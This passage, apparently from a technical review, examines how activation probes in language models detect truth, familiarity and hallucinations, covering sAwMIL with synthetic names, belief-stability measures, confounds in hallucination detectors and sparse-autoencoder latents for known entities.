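| City Locations | GeoNames, cities of at least 30,000 people | 2,768 | 2,732 | 1,752 |
| Medical Indications | DrugBank, drugs and the conditions they treat | 2,961 | 2,942 | 1,000 |
| Word Definitions | WordsAPI, nouns with their synonyms and types | 2,520 | 2,480 | 3,500 |

### Making and screening synthetic names

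All the "neither" statements use fabricated names, which the researchers call synthetic. They made them with a Markov chain, a procedure that builds a word piece by piece according to how often the pieces follow one another in real words. It first cuts each real word into overlapping fragments, so "ability" gives "ab", "bi", "il" and so on. The probability of moving from fragment $i$ to fragment $j$ is

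$$T(j \mid i) = \frac{\text{count}(i \to j)}{\sum_x \text{count}(i \to x)}$$

If "il" occurs 100 times in the list and "li" follows it 30 times, the generator continues "il" with "li" 30% of the time. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used two-letter fragments for countries and three-letter fragments for everything else, so the results resemble real names of the same type. They then removed names that turned out to exist:

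| Type of name | Generated | First check | Left | Left after a web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | Not in GeoNames, including alternative names | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | Not in GeoNames | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | A biomedical tagging program does not label it a chemical | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | Not among the diseases in the dataset | 181 | 131 |
| Nouns and their properties | 4,000 | Not in several dictionaries and word lists | 3,305 | No search |

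Each web search paired a name with its type, as in "medicine Alostat". A place or drug name was also dropped if the search found a real name that differed by only one or two letters.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had no access to the models' training data, so they claim only that a model is highly unlikely to have learned anything about these entities. A search for a medicine by name could easily miss a surname or a company with the same spelling. They also published the datasets, so later models may train on the names.

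Screening the drug names introduced a confound. Real names stayed in the dataset only if the tagging program labelled them as chemicals, and synthetic names stayed only if it did not. The two groups therefore differ in how much they resemble drug names, at least by that program's labels. A probe could use this difference to pick out the "neither" statements without detecting anything about what the model has learned.

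### How sAwMIL works

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe called sAwMIL, short for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. In multiple-instance learning, each label applies to a group of items, called a bag, rather than to a single item. A bag is positive if at least one of its items is positive, and negative otherwise. In sAwMIL, each statement is a bag and the activations at its tokens are the items, so the researcher doesn't have to decide in advance which token to probe.

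sAwMIL trains three separate probes, one each for "true", "false" and "neither". The probe for "true" takes true statements as positive bags and all others as negative. Its training has three stages:

1. **Fit a boundary to the bags.** A support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the widest possible gap between two classes, tries to give every token in a negative bag a score of −1 or less. For a positive bag with $L$ tokens, it only asks for an average score of at least $(2-L)/L$. With eight tokens this is −0.75, the average if one token scores +1 and the other seven score −1.
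2. **Choose the informative tokens.** In the positive bags, a token keeps a positive label only if its score is among the highest and it belongs to the part that settles the truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". All other tokens become negative.
3. **Fit the final boundary.** An ordinary support vector machine trains on the relabelled tokens and ignores the bags.

A softmax then turns the scores of the three probes into probabilities for the three labels. The last step, conformal prediction, uses a separate set of labelled statements to decide which labels remain plausible. It first measures how badly each candidate label $y$ fits the probabilities:

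$$a(y) = \frac{1 - \left(p_y - \max_{i \neq y} p_i\right)}{2}$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.7 for true, 0.2 for false and 0.1 for neither. The misfit is then 0.25 for true, 0.75 for false and 0.80 for neither. The probe keeps a label if more than 10% of the separate statements fit their own correct labels at least as badly. It returns a verdict if exactly one label remains and abstains otherwise.

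If the separate statements and the test statements come from the same distribution, the remaining labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. "Correct" here means matching the dataset, which labels "The city of Bissau is in Congo" as false even if the model never learned about Bissau. Conformal prediction therefore makes the probe's confidence more reliable but does not solve the second problem on the list, that labels may not match what the model has learned. sAwMIL addresses that problem only by including synthetic statements, and it still trains on real statements that some models may have had no basis to judge.

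### Comparison with ordinary probes

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared sAwMIL with three linear probes trained only on true and false statements. They applied conformal prediction to these probes too, and counted a statement as "neither" unless exactly one of the two labels remained. The probes still often failed on synthetic statements. One probe on Llama-3-8B, which used the difference between the average true and average false activations, gave most synthetic city statements scores typical of true or false ones. Conformal prediction ensures that most true and false statements fall within the expected range of scores, but it doesn't prevent other statements from falling there too.

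The comparison favours sAwMIL because it was trained on labelled "neither" statements. A fairer comparison is with a support vector machine trained on the same three classes but only on last tokens. sAwMIL beat it in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. Their average performance was similar when both used only the last token. The gap appeared when both classified whole sentences, which the support vector machine had not been trained to do. Much of sAwMIL's advantage over the ordinary probes therefore seems to come from adding a third class, and the rest from using all the tokens.

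They trained sAwMIL on one dataset and tested it on the others to find out whether it had learned something specific to one subject. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is random, averaged over the 16 models. They are calculated without abstentions and with the best layer chosen for each test, which makes them somewhat optimistic.

| Trained on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicine | Tested on words |
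|---|---|---|---|
| City Locations | 0.963 | 0.624 | 0.633 |
| Medical Indications | 0.818 | 0.790 | 0.698 |
| Word Definitions | 0.896 | 0.723 | 0.868 |

The averages on unfamiliar datasets rose from 0.63 to 0.82, 0.76 to 0.88, and 0.81 to 0.86 when abstentions were allowed and excluded from the scoring.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad conclude that models have a third kind of signal, distinct from those for true and false. The transfer results make it unlikely that the probe had only memorised names. But the synthetic names in all three datasets come from the same kind of generator, so a probe that detects machine-made spelling could also transfer. Even if the signal reflects what the model has learned, it may reflect recognition of the entity rather than a judgment about the statement. Testing the probe on obscure real names would help separate these explanations. The researchers say their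 synthetic statements need further validation as stand-ins for what models don't know.

They also argue that truth and falsehood are not exact opposites, because the measured cosines between the directions of the "true" and "false" probes were higher than −1, the value for exact opposites. Some of this difference would arise from the design alone. If the average true statement is at (1, 0), the average false one at (−1, 0) and the average "neither" one at (0, 1), then true and false are exact opposites. But the direction from the average of the other two classes to a class's own average is (1.5, −0.5) for "true" and (−1.5, −0.5) for "false". The cosine between these directions is −0.8, because both also point away from "neither".

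The last experiment tested whether the models use these directions. Before a model produced an answer such as "Latvia", the researchers moved its activation along or against the "true" direction. They compared the resulting change in the correct answer's log-probability with the change for a random answer of the same length. With the stronger push, the difference was statistically significant in 41 of 48 combinations for sAwMIL. It was significant in 40 for one of the ordinary probes, which also tracks negation, and in 24 for the one based on average activations. So a direction can affect a model's answers even if the probe that found it handles "neither" statements badly. The researchers did not steer with the "neither" direction, so there is no comparable evidence that models use that signal.

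### Treating invented statements as true

Fictional entities can be familiar to a language model even though they do not exist. Bikini Bottom, the underwater city in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*, probably appears often in training data. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, added fictional statements to the three datasets. They labelled these statements "neither", even those that were true within the story, because they were studying truth in the real world. They also generated a second synthetic set with letter patterns modelled on the fictional names.

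The average probability that each model gave to the tokens of the names served as a check on familiarity. For Llama-3-8B on cities, this average was 0.229 in true statements, 0.220 in false ones, 0.160 in fictional ones and 0.023 in synthetic ones. The measure barely distinguishes true statements from false ones but clearly separates the synthetic names from the rest.

The main experiment used 21 models to test how stable the verdicts on true statements are. The researchers first trained sAwMIL to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved one group, such as the synthetic statements, to the "true" side and retrained the probe. They counted a retraction whenever the original probe accepted a true test statement and the retrained one rejected it. The table gives the total number of retractions for all models and, in brackets, that total as a share of the originally accepted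 statements.

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Medicine | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, modelled on real names | 97 (0.8%) | 384 (3.0%) | 522 (5.1%) |
| Synthetic, modelled on fictional names | 112 (0.9%) | 396 (3.1%) | 586 (5.7%) |
| Fictional | 271 (2.2%) | 237 (1.9%) | 528 (5.1%) |
| Fictional, only those true in the story | 217 (1.8%) | 252 (2.0%) | 500 (4.9%) |
| Random vectors resembling activations | 241 (1.9%) | 389 (3.1%) | 495 (4.8%) |

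When synthetic city statements modelled on real names counted as true, the retrained probe accepted 461 true statements that the original had rejected, and rejected 97 that the original had accepted.

In a second version of the experiment, the researchers prompted the model with 100 statements from one group before each true test statement, then asked whether the test statement was true, false or neither. This had much larger effects. For cities, the median model retracted 51% and 53% of its "true" answers after the two kinds of synthetic statements, compared with 27% after fictional ones. For words, the figures were 49% and 67%, compared with 34%.

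Dies and colleagues infer that unfamiliar statements generally disturb a model's judgments more than familiar ones. The prompting results for cities and words fit this, but the retrained probes provide much weaker support. For cities, fictional statements caused more than twice as many retractions as synthetic ones, and for medicine and words, random vectors caused nearly as many as synthetic statements. The groups also differed in size, which affects how far the boundary moves. Retraining changed only the probe's labels and left the model the same, so a retraction shows how the activations are arranged, not that the model abandoned a belief.

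The number of retractions also depends on the probe. Under the same relabelling, a simpler probe based on average activations gave 932 retractions for cities, compared with 97 for sAwMIL. In the prompting version, 100 meaningless statements might make the model more likely to answer "neither" to whatever follows, and such an answer would also count as a retraction. Dies and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate familiarity from other properties that vary with it.

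### A graded measure of stability

A later measure assesses each statement against the others that a model seems to accept. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its support for the statement about Oslo is then more fragile. They define the stability of a believed statement $P$ as

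$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X \setminus \{P\}|}$$

$X$ contains every test statement that sAwMIL classifies as true or neither. The threshold $t$ is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements it classifies as true. To estimate $\Pr(P \mid x)$, the researchers run "Given $x$, $P$." through the model and apply another sAwMIL probe. If $\Pr(P \mid x)$ is above $t$ for 88 of 100 other statements $x$, the stability of $P$ is 0.88.

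Across 12 models, the median average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicine and 0.74 for words. A statement's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability. To test whether stability predicts behaviour, the researchers paired statements with similar probabilities but different stabilities, then challenged each model's answers three times in conversation. The less stable statement's probability moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and dataset. The median differences were small, between 0.011 and 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero. The measure counts increases in support as well as decreases, so it does not specifically show that models gave up their answers.

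It is hard to tell how much of the measured instability comes from the model and how much from the probe. In the training data for the second probe, "Given $x$, $P$." has the same label as $P$ whenever $x$ is true or neither. A probe that reproduced these labels perfectly would classify the combined statement as true for every true $P$ and every $x$ that belongs in $X$, so nearly all stabilities would be close to 1. Lower values may therefore be probe errors. The same statements tended to be unusually stable or unstable across models, which rules out purely random error, but Dies and colleagues note that using the same statements and probing method for every model could also produce this pattern.

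The synthetic statements also affect the score, because a probe that works as intended puts them in $X$. A statement about Oslo then has to remain probable after premises such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". Synthetic statements make up 41% of Word Definitions, 24% of City Locations and 14% of Medical Indications, so a difference in stability between datasets may partly reflect how many invented premises each contains.

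## Familiarity mistaken for correctness in hallucination detectors

A hallucination detector scores a model's answers by how likely they are to be wrong, and many detectors use a probe on the model's activations. Azaria and Mitchell made an early case for such probes in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They argued that a model needs some internal notion of whether a sentence is true in order to predict the text that follows it. If they are right, activations should differ between correct and wrong answers, whatever the question is about.

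Cheang and colleagues think that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something it learned about the subject. Recalled answers tend to be correct, and guesses about unknown people tend to be wrong, so a probe that only detects recall can look like a probe for correctness. (*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* similarly separates familiarity from reliability.) The two kinds of probe should give different results when a model draws on what it has learned about a familiar subject and still gets the answer wrong. If a model gives Chicago as Obama's birthplace, a probe for correctness should flag the answer, but a probe for recall should not.

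### Sorting errors by their dependence on the name

To find such errors, Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 for the father, mother, spouse or birth date of people in Wikidata, 12,293 questions in all. They avoided relations such as citizenship, which a name often gives away. They then blocked attention from the person's name, much as Geva and colleagues had done, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed:

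$$\text{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

$P$ is the normal distribution over next tokens, $Q$ is the distribution with the name blocked, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The result, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero if blocking the name doesn't change the distribution. Cheang and colleagues used the average divergence of the correct answers as a threshold. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if its divergence was above the threshold, and an unassociated hallucination otherwise.

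| Answers | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |

For Llama, 16% of the errors were associated hallucinations, in which the wrong answer depends heavily on the name. Unlike an HK+ error, an associated hallucination can occur even when the model does not hold the correct answer.

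Associated hallucinations were mostly about well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. In the least-viewed group, 5% of Llama's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated ones. In the most-viewed group, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of the errors in the least-viewed group and 29% in the most-viewed group.

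The activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, also differed. Within each category they started out with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. By layer 25 of Llama, the average had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues explain that information about a particular person makes the activations less alike. Without it, the activations mostly reflect the wording of the prompt, which many questions share. The unassociated hallucinations therefore form a cluster that a probe can easily find, while the associated ones lie among the correct answers.

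### How far the labels determine the result

Part of this result is circular. Cheang and colleagues selected the associated hallucinations for their dependence on attention from the name, so these errors were bound to resemble correct answers in that respect. They acknowledge this and point to two other interventions, one that corrupted the activations at the name's tokens and one that corrupted those at the last token of the prompt. Both had large effects on correct answers and associated hallucinations, but weaker effects on unassociated hallucinations.

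This only partly answers the objection. Corrupting a name's activations and blocking attention from them both keep the same information from reaching the answer, so the results should be similar. The sorting may also have selected confident errors. When a model spreads its probability over many possible fathers, blocking the name can change little, and the error counts as unassociated. Cheang and colleagues did find that the model's probabilities were more concentrated for associated hallucinations. The popularity figures are better independent evidence, because the labelling did not use page views.

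An answer can depend on a name without being recalled. A model that knows nothing about a man called Peter Novak could guess that his father was also called Novak, and blocking the name would disrupt that guess too. But if such guesses often passed the threshold, there should be many associated hallucinations about obscure people, since the model could guess from their surnames in the same way. Associated hallucinations made up only 1% of answers in the least-viewed group.

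### Detection results for each kind of error

For each kind of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers and tested them on 200 of each. They also tested three measures that don't use activations. The table gives the AUROC for separating Llama's errors from its correct answers.

| What the detector uses | Unassociated | Associated |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
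| Activation at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Mistral showed the same pattern, with 0.92 and 0.63 for the last token. The predictor in the page-view row uses only how famous the person is, not the model or its answer, and still reaches an AUROC of 0.87 on unassociated hallucinations. Most of the probes' performance there therefore does not require a signal for correctness.

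The threshold used to define associated hallucinations could by itself produce a score like their 0.69, even if the activations contained no signal for correctness. Every associated hallucination depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, while correct answers fall on both sides of that average. Suppose half of the correct answers fall below it, and the other half depend on the name as strongly as the associated hallucinations do. A probe that measured only this dependence would rank the errors above the first half every time and above the second half by chance, for an AUROC of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. Comparing the errors only with correct answers above the same threshold would remove this advantage.

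Cheang and colleagues also tried to teach Llama to refuse. In each run, they fine-tuned it on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, with each wrong answer replaced by a refusal. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82% of new questions that had produced such errors. It refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so the training did not help it distinguish the two. After training on associated hallucinations instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had produced them and 23.5% of those that had produced unassociated ones.

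### What a pooled score hides

Most evaluations put all errors together. A random wrong answer from Llama is unassociated with probability $7{,}381/8{,}787 = 0.84$, so the pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the scores for the two kinds. Take a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated hallucinations and 0.58 on associated ones, values chosen for illustration:

$$0.84 \times 0.90 + 0.16 \times 0.58 \approx 0.85$$

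A score of 0.85 looks respectable, although the detector is close to chance on the errors about well-known people.

The formula holds for a single detector that scores both kinds of error on the same scale, against the same correct answers. It cannot combine the probe results in the table above, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind. Answer probability needs no training, so its two figures can be combined to give about 0.80. Training on a mixture of both kinds can weaken a probe even on the errors that are easier to detect. When Cheang and colleagues did this, the AUROC on unassociated hallucinations fell from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

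The pooled score also depends on which people the questions cover. If the illustrative detector kept the same two AUROCs, it would score about 0.81 on errors about the most-viewed people, where 29% of errors are associated, and about 0.90 on errors about the least-viewed. Adding obscure names to a benchmark would therefore raise the detector's score without improving the detector. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting results for the two kinds of error separately.

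### Clues in the question

Fame is one of several properties of a question that predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Llama-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes-no questions in the Mintaka dataset but only 40% of those that asked for a number. A probe can exploit this difference by detecting the type of question. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such clues. Some come from faulty marking. ParaRel, a dataset of facts in 31 domains, accepts only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many field-of-work questions have this fault, a probe can learn to predict "wrong" for all of them.

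Seo and colleagues estimate the combined effect of these clues as follows:

1. They have a language model answer the questions and mark each answer right or wrong.
2. They run the questions through Sentence-BERT, a network with 22.7 million parameters that turns a text into a vector. It is too small to hold many facts.
3. They train a classifier to predict from these vectors whether the large model answered correctly.

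The Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE) is the classifier's score. The classifier has no access to the large model's activations, so it can succeed only by using properties of the questions. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AQE ranged from an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets, so a detector could score that high without any information from inside the model.

On ParaRel, a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.888 and the AQE was 0.826. Seo and colleagues attribute the difference of 0.062 to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. When they tested both on domains absent from the training data, the AQE fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703, a difference of 0.128. They conclude that probes use more information about the model when the question offers fewer clues.

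That conclusion depends on how one measures the advantage. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so an AQE of 0.826 leaves little room for improvement. *Masked by Consensus* measures the advantage as a share of the possible improvement. By that measure, the probe's advantage was 35% on familiar domains and 30% on new ones, while for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters it was 22% and 33%. The fall in the probe's own score, from 0.89 to 0.70, does not depend on this choice.

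The AQE may also remove too much. Sentence-BERT might represent some names as famous, which would help its classifier predict that Llama knows about them. Fame is a property of the question in the sense that it is the same for every model, but it is also a large part of why a model recognises a name.

Seo and colleagues also tested the model's output probabilities. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for its first token. On new ParaRel domains, this single number gave an AUROC of 0.731, slightly better than the probe, which could use all 4,096 numbers in an activation. On familiar domains it scored 0.692, well below the probe, so much of the probe's advantage there did not carry over to new domains.

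### Associations between names and answers

In ordinary training data, it is hard to know how strongly a model associates a name with an answer. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, created data in which they could set that strength. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as birth city and employer, and trained small models from scratch on texts describing half of them. They linked each surname to particular attributes, much as a surname ending in "kov" suggests a Russian birthplace. With probability $\rho$, a person's attribute was the one linked to their surname, and otherwise it was random.

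Some detectors worked well when $\rho$ was zero, but at 0.9 the detectors did much worse, whether they used output probabilities, attention or a linear probe. The same happened when Wang and colleagues trained SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters, on the invented facts. They also trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters to answer "I don't know" about people missing from the data. With stronger surname patterns, these models refused less often and recalled fewer facts about people in the data, and larger models did no better.

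A simplified mathematical setting suggests why confidence fails as a detector. Each item has a label of $+1$ or $-1$. In one region, where a pattern holds, the expected label occurs 99% of the time, so the average label has magnitude $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$. Elsewhere the labels are random and average zero. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model can memorise all its training items and still predict close to 0.98 for new items in the patterned region. A detector that flags predictions below a threshold lower than 0.98 will then miss these new items, although the model never learned about them. The proof covers kernel regression, a classical method that approximates very wide neural networks, but not language models as developers train them.

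Confident guesses in this patterned region are correct 99% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that confidence cannot separate what a model learned from what it inferred, which is a different task from separating right answers from wrong ones. If a surname usually indicates the birthplace, a model can be justifiably confident about where someone was born without having learned about that person.

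Wang and colleagues tested existing models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. To measure how strongly a question was associated with a model's answer, they took the Wikipedia articles that mention the entities in either one and calculated the share that mention both. As this overlap rose, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, reported higher confidence and repeated the same answer more often across ten attempts. For the two smaller models, every detector also got worse as the overlap rose, and most were barely above chance in the fifth of questions with the highest overlap. Right and wrong answers in that group are both strongly associated with the question, so a detector that relies on association has difficulty telling them apart.

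### Popular wrong answers

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) studied the wrong answers six models gave when asked for the directors of films, the performers of songs and the birthplaces of basketball players. They measured an entity's popularity by counting its links to Wikipedia pages in different languages. Depending on the dataset, about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) were more popular than the correct one, and 20% to 40% appeared together with the question's entity in more Wikipedia articles than the correct one did. Naming a film's producer instead of its director is an example of the second kind of error. The table describes ChatGPT's wrong answers.

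| Question | Median links, correct answer | Median links, ChatGPT's answer | Share of distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed the film? | 21 | 5 | 79% |
| Who performed the song? | 31.5 | 39 | 82% |
| Where was the player born? | 75 | 186 | 13% |

For players' birthplaces, the model kept giving the same well-known cities, as one would expect if it was guessing from general frequencies. For films, some of the wrong directors it gave were more famous than the right one, but the typical wrong director was much less famous. A preference for popular answers therefore explains the errors about players better than those about films.

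Ni and colleagues then tested whether a model is more confident in a wrong answer that often appears with the question's entity. After controlling for the popularity of both entities, they found correlations of 0.50 for films and 0.66 for songs in ChatGPT. The other five models had weaker correlations, from 0.18 to 0.27 for films and 0.14 to 0.46 for songs. ChatGPT had almost no correlation for basketball players, perhaps because the typical wrong city appeared with the player in only one article, which left little variation to correlate with confidence.

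These counts can also improve a detector, because correct answers tend to have even stronger associations with the question than wrong ones. Ni and colleagues used popularity and co-occurrence to adjust the models' confidence. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 0.765 to 0.254, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.356 to 0.050. The popularity and co-occurrence data came from Wikipedia and Wikidata, but they report that a model's own estimates of popularity can be used instead.

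### What the model believes about its answer

A probe could also detect whether the model would endorse its own answer. Models usually endorse correct answers and reject wrong ones, so ordinary test data cannot show which of the two a probe detects. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which they differ. The main experiment used maths problems and questions about film actors, with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters:

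1. The model answered each question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random.
2. In a separate prompt, the model judged whether each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model gave "yes" a probability of at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for both answers.
3. Lu took the activation at the last token of each answer, before the model saw the request for a judgement.

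Each question contributes one right and one wrong answer, so neither the difficulty of the question nor the fame of the film can explain a difference between them. Lu then subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, a common way to build a truth probe. A probe for correctness should score correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. In all eight transfers between maths and films, the wrong but endorsed answers scored higher, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.87.

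Lu next tried to separate the two properties. Let $\mu$ be the average activation of a group, with subscripts for correct or wrong ($c$, $w$) and for the model's yes or no ($y$, $n$). The two directions are

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{truth}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{cy} - \mu_{wy}) + (\mu_{cn} - \mu_{wn})\right]$$

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{judge}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mu_{cy} - \mu_{cn}) + (\mu_{wy} - \mu_{wn})\right]$$

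The truth direction compares correct with wrong answers while holding the model's judgement fixed, and the judgement direction compares answers by the model's judgement while holding correctness fixed. Lu fitted both on one subject and tested them on the other, using only answers where judgement and correctness disagreed. The judgement direction predicted the model's judgement with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.93. The truth direction predicted correctness with AUROCs of 0.17 to 0.44, worse than chance every time. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, the judgement direction again scored above chance and the truth direction below chance in all 16 tests.

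A score below chance does not mean that the activations contain no information about correctness. Subtracting the second formula from the first gives $\mu_{cn} - \mu_{wy}$, which is the difference between the two groups in the test. If the test data have the same averages as the data used for fitting, the truth direction therefore separates the groups' average scores by

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{truth}} \cdot (\mu_{cn} - \mu_{wy}) = \|\mathbf{w}_{\text{truth}}\|^2 - \mathbf{w}_{\text{truth}} \cdot \mathbf{w}_{\text{judge}}$$

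This is negative if the two directions point partly the same way and the judgement direction is long enough. So there may be a signal for correctness that overlaps with a stronger signal for judgement. Lu did not test nonlinear probes or probes adapted to the new subject, which might separate the two signals better. The one exception when Lu fitted and tested the directions on the same subject was Llama-3.1-8B on maths, where the truth direction predicted correctness better than chance.

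The cases in this test were selected because the model's judgement disagreed with correctness, and Lu does not estimate how common such cases are in ordinary use. Where judgement and correctness mostly agree, a probe for judgement will still catch many errors, but it will miss wrong answers that the model would judge correct if asked. It is also unclear what the judgement is based on. Lu mentions evidence for the answer, familiarity and fluency as possibilities, so the model may judge some answers correct because they seem familiar.

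### Evidence for a correctness signal and tests on new data

Some results are hard to explain by clues in the text. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment, in which a small neural network reads activations and classifies statements about cities, animals and other topics as true or false. They always tested the network on a topic missing from its training data. It was right 83% of the time with activations from the middle layer of Llama-2-7b, but only 54% of the time with activations from BERT, so the wording of the statements held few clues to whether they were true.

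Many of the false statements were absurd, such as one about zebras flying. Servedio and colleagues replaced them with false statements that Llama assigned about the same probability as the true ones, or higher, and dropped facts whose true version had a low probability. Accuracy was still 77%. A general preference for predictable text cannot explain this result, although the probe might be responding to how strongly the subject and the answer are associated.

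In their last experiment, they used answers the models had produced themselves. They asked each quiz question ten times and kept only those the model answered correctly about half the time. Even probes trained on such answers averaged at most 59% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Because each question supplied both right and wrong answers, a probe could gain nothing by detecting whether the subject was familiar. The drop would be expected if familiarity had helped earlier probes. But the model's answers to these questions were also inconsistent, so it may have had no settled knowledge for a probe to find.

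Gekhman and colleagues' results on hidden knowledge are stronger evidence for a signal beyond familiarity. Their probes were better than any measure based on the model's output at ranking correct answers above wrong answers to the same question, so the signal must have varied with the answer. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues also found information about correctness in activations. According to Servedio and colleagues' summary, this information did not transfer well between datasets for different tasks. Orgad, Toker and colleagues took this to mean that models encode correctness differently for different tasks. Both results are compatible with Cheang and colleagues' finding that recall is easier to detect. A probe trained on mixed errors could use recall, a signal specific to the task, or both.

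Dubanowska and colleagues found that detectors transferred even worse when the errors contradicted a text supplied in the prompt. For Llama-2-7B, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the three-task benchmark it was trained on. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the same kind of probe scored 0.51, and four more elaborate detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.55. These errors don't depend on recall from training, so the results reveal little about familiarity, but they show that a detector can score well on one dataset and near chance on another. Dubanowska and colleagues advise researchers to test detectors on a dataset not used for training or tuning, and to compare them with simple rules based on the type of task. They also suggest replacing the search for a general hallucination detector with narrower tests, such as whether the model knows a given entity.

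## How a model recognises an entity internally

Whether a model has learned about an entity is a narrower question than whether its answers are correct. Recognition is an internal difference between how a model processes entities it has learned about and those it has not. It involves only the entity, while recall also involves a particular fact about the entity.

Word order in a prompt helps separate the effect of the entity from the effect of the question. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the title comes before the words that specify the fact. Attention carries information only forwards, so the activation at the title's last token cannot depend on whether the question is about the director or the running time. Any difference between known and unknown films at that token must therefore come from the films or their names.

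Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a difference in Gemma 2 and repeated much of the work on Llama 3.1 8B. They searched among directions that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had already found without labels, instead of training a probe to separate known from unknown entities.

### Splitting an activation into latents

An SAE first converts an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a longer list of numbers, one for each latent:

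$$a(\mathbf{x}) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}(\mathbf{x}W_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

JumpReLU sets a number to zero if it is below the latent's threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.9 stays 0.9. A latent is active on a token if its number is above zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation from the active latents:

$$\text{SAE}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

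Each latent has a fixed direction $\mathbf{d}_j$, and its number determines how much of that direction goes into the sum. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \text{SAE}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda\|a(\mathbf{x})\|_0$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises the number of active latents. The penalty leaves only a few latents active on any one token, which makes it easier to work out what each one responds to.

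The sum also suggests a way to intervene. Raising a latent's number by $\alpha$ would add $\alpha\mathbf{d}_j$ to the reconstruction, so a researcher can add the same vector to the model's own activation:

$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j$$

This is steering, and $\alpha$ is its strength.

### Latents for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues ran the model on the basketball players, films, cities and songs that they had labelled as known or unknown, and applied a public collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2. For each latent, they measured the fraction of known and of unknown entities on which it was active at the last token of the name. The separation score is the difference between the two:

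$$s^{\text{unknown}} = f^{\text{unknown}} - f^{\text{known}}, \qquad s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

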